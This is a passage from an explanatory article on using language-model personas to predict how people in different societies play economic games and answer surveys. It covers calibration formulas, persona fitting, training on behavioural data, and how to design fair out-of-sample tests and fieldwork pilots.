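The sentences have to be narrow because a model tends to infer too much from them. If a sentence says that a person opposes homosexuality, for example, the model tends to infer that the person is conservative about everything else. The predictions got worse when the instructions for writing the sentences didn't guard against this.

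In May 2026, Abels and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, on 35 other questions from the same survey. The value personas gave better predictions than either country names or demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. They helped most in countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts had done worst. Adding the country's name to a value persona made only a modest difference.

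Some of the new questions were closely related to the old ones. For example, a person's view of homosexuality is a good predictor of their view of divorce. The test also included no games, and survey answers only weakly predict choices made for money, so the improvement may not carry over to offers in the ultimatum game.

The personas' answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also drags the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected this with the formula

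new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* × *answer*)

where *T* sets the spread and *β* moves the average back to where it was. Here is an invented example with answers from 1 to 4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 2% | 8% | 80% | 10% | 2.98 | 0.51 |
| With *T* = 2 only | 9% | 17% | 55% | 19% | 2.85 | 0.83 |
| With *T* = 2 and the average restored | 6% | 14% | 56% | 24% | 2.98 | 0.79 |

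They chose *T* for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected spread was much closer to the spread of human answers. The same formula could be applied to gifts in the dictator game, but it leaves the average unchanged even when the average is wrong. It also can't widen the spread for a model that gives half with certainty, because every other gift has a probability of zero and the formula leaves zeros unchanged.

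### Personas built from measured behavior

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, started from a survey in which 1,000 Americans made choices with money at stake. The survey yields 21 measures per person, including altruism, trust, patience, dislike of inequality and willingness to punish, both socially and antisocially.

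Kitadai and colleagues created 1,000 simulated players, each with one real person's 21 scores, age and gender. These players either divided 100 coins in an ultimatum game or responded to offers that real people had made. The researchers compared the results with those of a separate experiment on human players. They also tried a shorter persona with only six of the scores. The table shows how much closer each persona brought the model's results to the human results, measured as the reduction in Wasserstein distance.

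| Model (August 2025) | Offers, 21 scores | Offers, 6 scores | Responses, 21 scores | Responses, 6 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 15% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 33% | 24% | 64% |

Adding personas improved the predicted responses more than the predicted offers in every case. Without personas, the models accepted almost anything above 20 coins, while people become gradually more likely to accept as the offer rises. A smaller distance from the human data isn't always a success. For example, Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time without personas, and its offers clustered tightly around 50 with them, so a thousand different personas still made much the same offer.

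Ferraz and colleagues' personality descriptions had the opposite effect, probably because they contained little about what to refuse, whereas dislike of inequality and willingness to punish directly affect that choice.

Kitadai and colleagues couldn't check whether a persona predicted the choices of the person it was based on, because the scores and the game results came from different people. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) made this check using 65 pieces of information on each of 522 Koreans in their thirties, who had said what they would pay for a concert and an exhibition if they could name the price. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B predicted the exact amount in 4% to 22% of cases, and in 16% to 34% when shown the person's real answers to earlier questions. Exact amounts are hard to predict, but more elaborate prompts, including life stories,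 did no better than a plain list of facts. The models were better at predicting group patterns, such as whether a given characteristic goes with a greater willingness to attend or pay.

### Training on human choices

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, so some researchers train the model itself on people's decisions. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on a large collection of psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) reports tests on people whose data the model had never seen and on unfamiliar tasks. One task replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, another offered three options where the training tasks had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which was not part of the training. In each test, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than ordinary Llama and specialized psychological models did.

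That is good evidence that this kind of training carries over to new tasks. The results for economic games are more mixed. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur had an average spread ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it ranked 18th of 20 models at predicting individuals. It was much closer than Gemini to people's ultimatum offers (a distance of 4.8 compared with 11.1), but only one model did worse than Centaur in the dictator game. When Centaur was asked to forecast choices instead of making them, its average distance over the seven games rose from 16.9 to 32.3, so whether it is better to ask for a choice or a forecast depends on the model.

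*BehaviorBench* also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. Training improved predictions of whole distributions by 46% to 63%, but predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%. The training data excluded the test subjects but did not exclude any country. A model can score well on pooled data by learning how the average classroom player behaves, which would not help it predict differences between cultures.

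### Agents built from theory

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, needed far less data because they used a theory to choose which personas to try. They began with a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, and so on.

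Manning and Horton wrote ten personas, most of which think a different number of steps ahead, and had GPT-4o play as each. They found the mix that best matched the choices of 108 students in one game, then checked it on two variants with different payoffs. After the mix passed this check, they registered predictions for four new games and recruited 955 people online to play them. The predictions had 53% to 73% less error than those of GPT-4o without personas.

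Testing on variants of the game matters because a single game is easy to fit. Ten personas of the form "You always pick 17" reproduced the students' choices perfectly but failed when the payoffs changed.

Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random, so that the result would hold on average for the whole family. Their agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.22 times as much as treating every choice as equally likely would.

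For games about sharing money, researchers gave each persona scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payoff. They fitted three such personas to six simple dictator games and tested them on eight new games with three players. The average error in the predicted share of people choosing each option fell from 26 to 21 percentage points. This gain is modest. People split fairly evenly in most of these games, so guessing 50% every time might have done as well.

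The method could suit fieldwork. For instance, researchers could fit personas to what Tsimané players give in the dictator game, then use those personas to predict what Tsimané players contribute in the public goods game. But this assumes that the same motives drive both games, which the field results give reason to doubt.

### Why a fitted correction proves little

The invented Model A predicted that the Machiguenga would offer 45%, but the measured offer was 26%. Subtracting 19 points makes the prediction perfect, but subtracting 64 points would do the same for a model that predicted 90%, because all the information about the Machiguenga is in the correction.

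A fairer correction uses only the other five societies, where Model A's predictions were 11.8 points too high on average. Subtracting this from its prediction for the Machiguenga gives 33%. That is still 7 points too high, but it uses no Machiguenga data, so the improvement is evidence about the model.

Personas built from survey answers are partly circular in the same way. A model given ten real answers from each of many Ghanaians can predict their other answers from how answers tend to go together. This is useful for filling gaps in a survey, but it isn't knowledge of Ghana. The problem is clearer in the country-specific versions of Llama that Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained, because their trust scores followed the survey used in training much more closely than they followed a different one.

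### A sound test

Nobody seems to have tested any of these corrections on games from societies that were left entirely out of the fitting. Leaving out only some of a society's people isn't enough, because the correction is still fitted to how the others play. Researchers should also leave out close neighbors, such as the Gnau when predicting how the Au play.

The number of societies matters more than the number of players in each. Manning and Horton had only about three people per game, but nearly 1,500 games. A cultural test will never have that many societies, and with 16 societies a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Researchers also can't draw societies at random from a complete list, so a good result in the societies they can reach may not hold elsewhere.

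The results should also be new, either from unpublished data that have never been online or, more safely, from the kind of future fieldwork that González Bonorino and colleagues propose. Researchers should register the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the predicted distribution for each society. Manning and Horton did this for their new games, and they had the model's answers before any person played.

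Where only old results are available, disguising the game makes them harder for a model to recall. Researchers can change the names, the sums and the story, as Centaur's developers did with their magic carpets. But people might play the disguised version differently, so it needs its own human results. When Manning and Horton changed the range of choices from 11–20 to 1–10, the most common choice in the basic game moved from the fourth-highest number to the third-highest, though the two versions are strategically the same. They had also recruited different people, so the range may not be the cause.

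Finally, researchers should compare the model's predictions with other forecasts. The easiest to obtain is the global average, calculated without the society in question. Expert forecasts are a harder test, and researchers should collect them from both anthropologists who know the society and economists who know only the game. People with relevant knowledge can also forecast badly. Even Tsimané villagers underestimated their neighbors' gifts, and Manning and Horton cite several studies in which researchers failed to predict the results of their own experiments. A model that beats the average but not the anthropologists may still be useful where no anthropologist has worked.

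### Should simulations pilot fieldwork?

Manning and Horton hope that researchers will use simulated people to try out ideas before paying for a large study. The case for this is strongest in fieldwork, which is slow and expensive and often allows only one attempt in each village. A few dollars' worth of simulated games can expose a confusing instruction. For example, when GPT-3.5 agents refused nearly every dictator split, it was a clear sign that something was wrong with the question.

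The objection is that mistakes in a pilot carry over into the study that follows. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two villages. If gifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, this takes about 63 people per village. A model with a spread ratio of 0.53 would predict a standard deviation of 10.6, which implies a sample of only 18 per village. With 18, the real chance of detecting the difference is about one in three.

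A misleading pilot can also lead a researcher to leave out the most interesting part of a study. If the simulated players never refuse a generous offer, the researcher may not ask about offers above half, and would then miss that people among the Au and the Gnau refuse such offers. A model that predicted an even split everywhere would have given Henrich little reason to take the ultimatum game to the Machiguenga.

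Small human pilots can also mislead, but their errors at least come from real people. A sensible compromise is for researchers to use simulations to add questions to a study but never to remove them, to base sample sizes on human data, and to test the final instructions on a few people in the field, as the researchers in Mongolia did.
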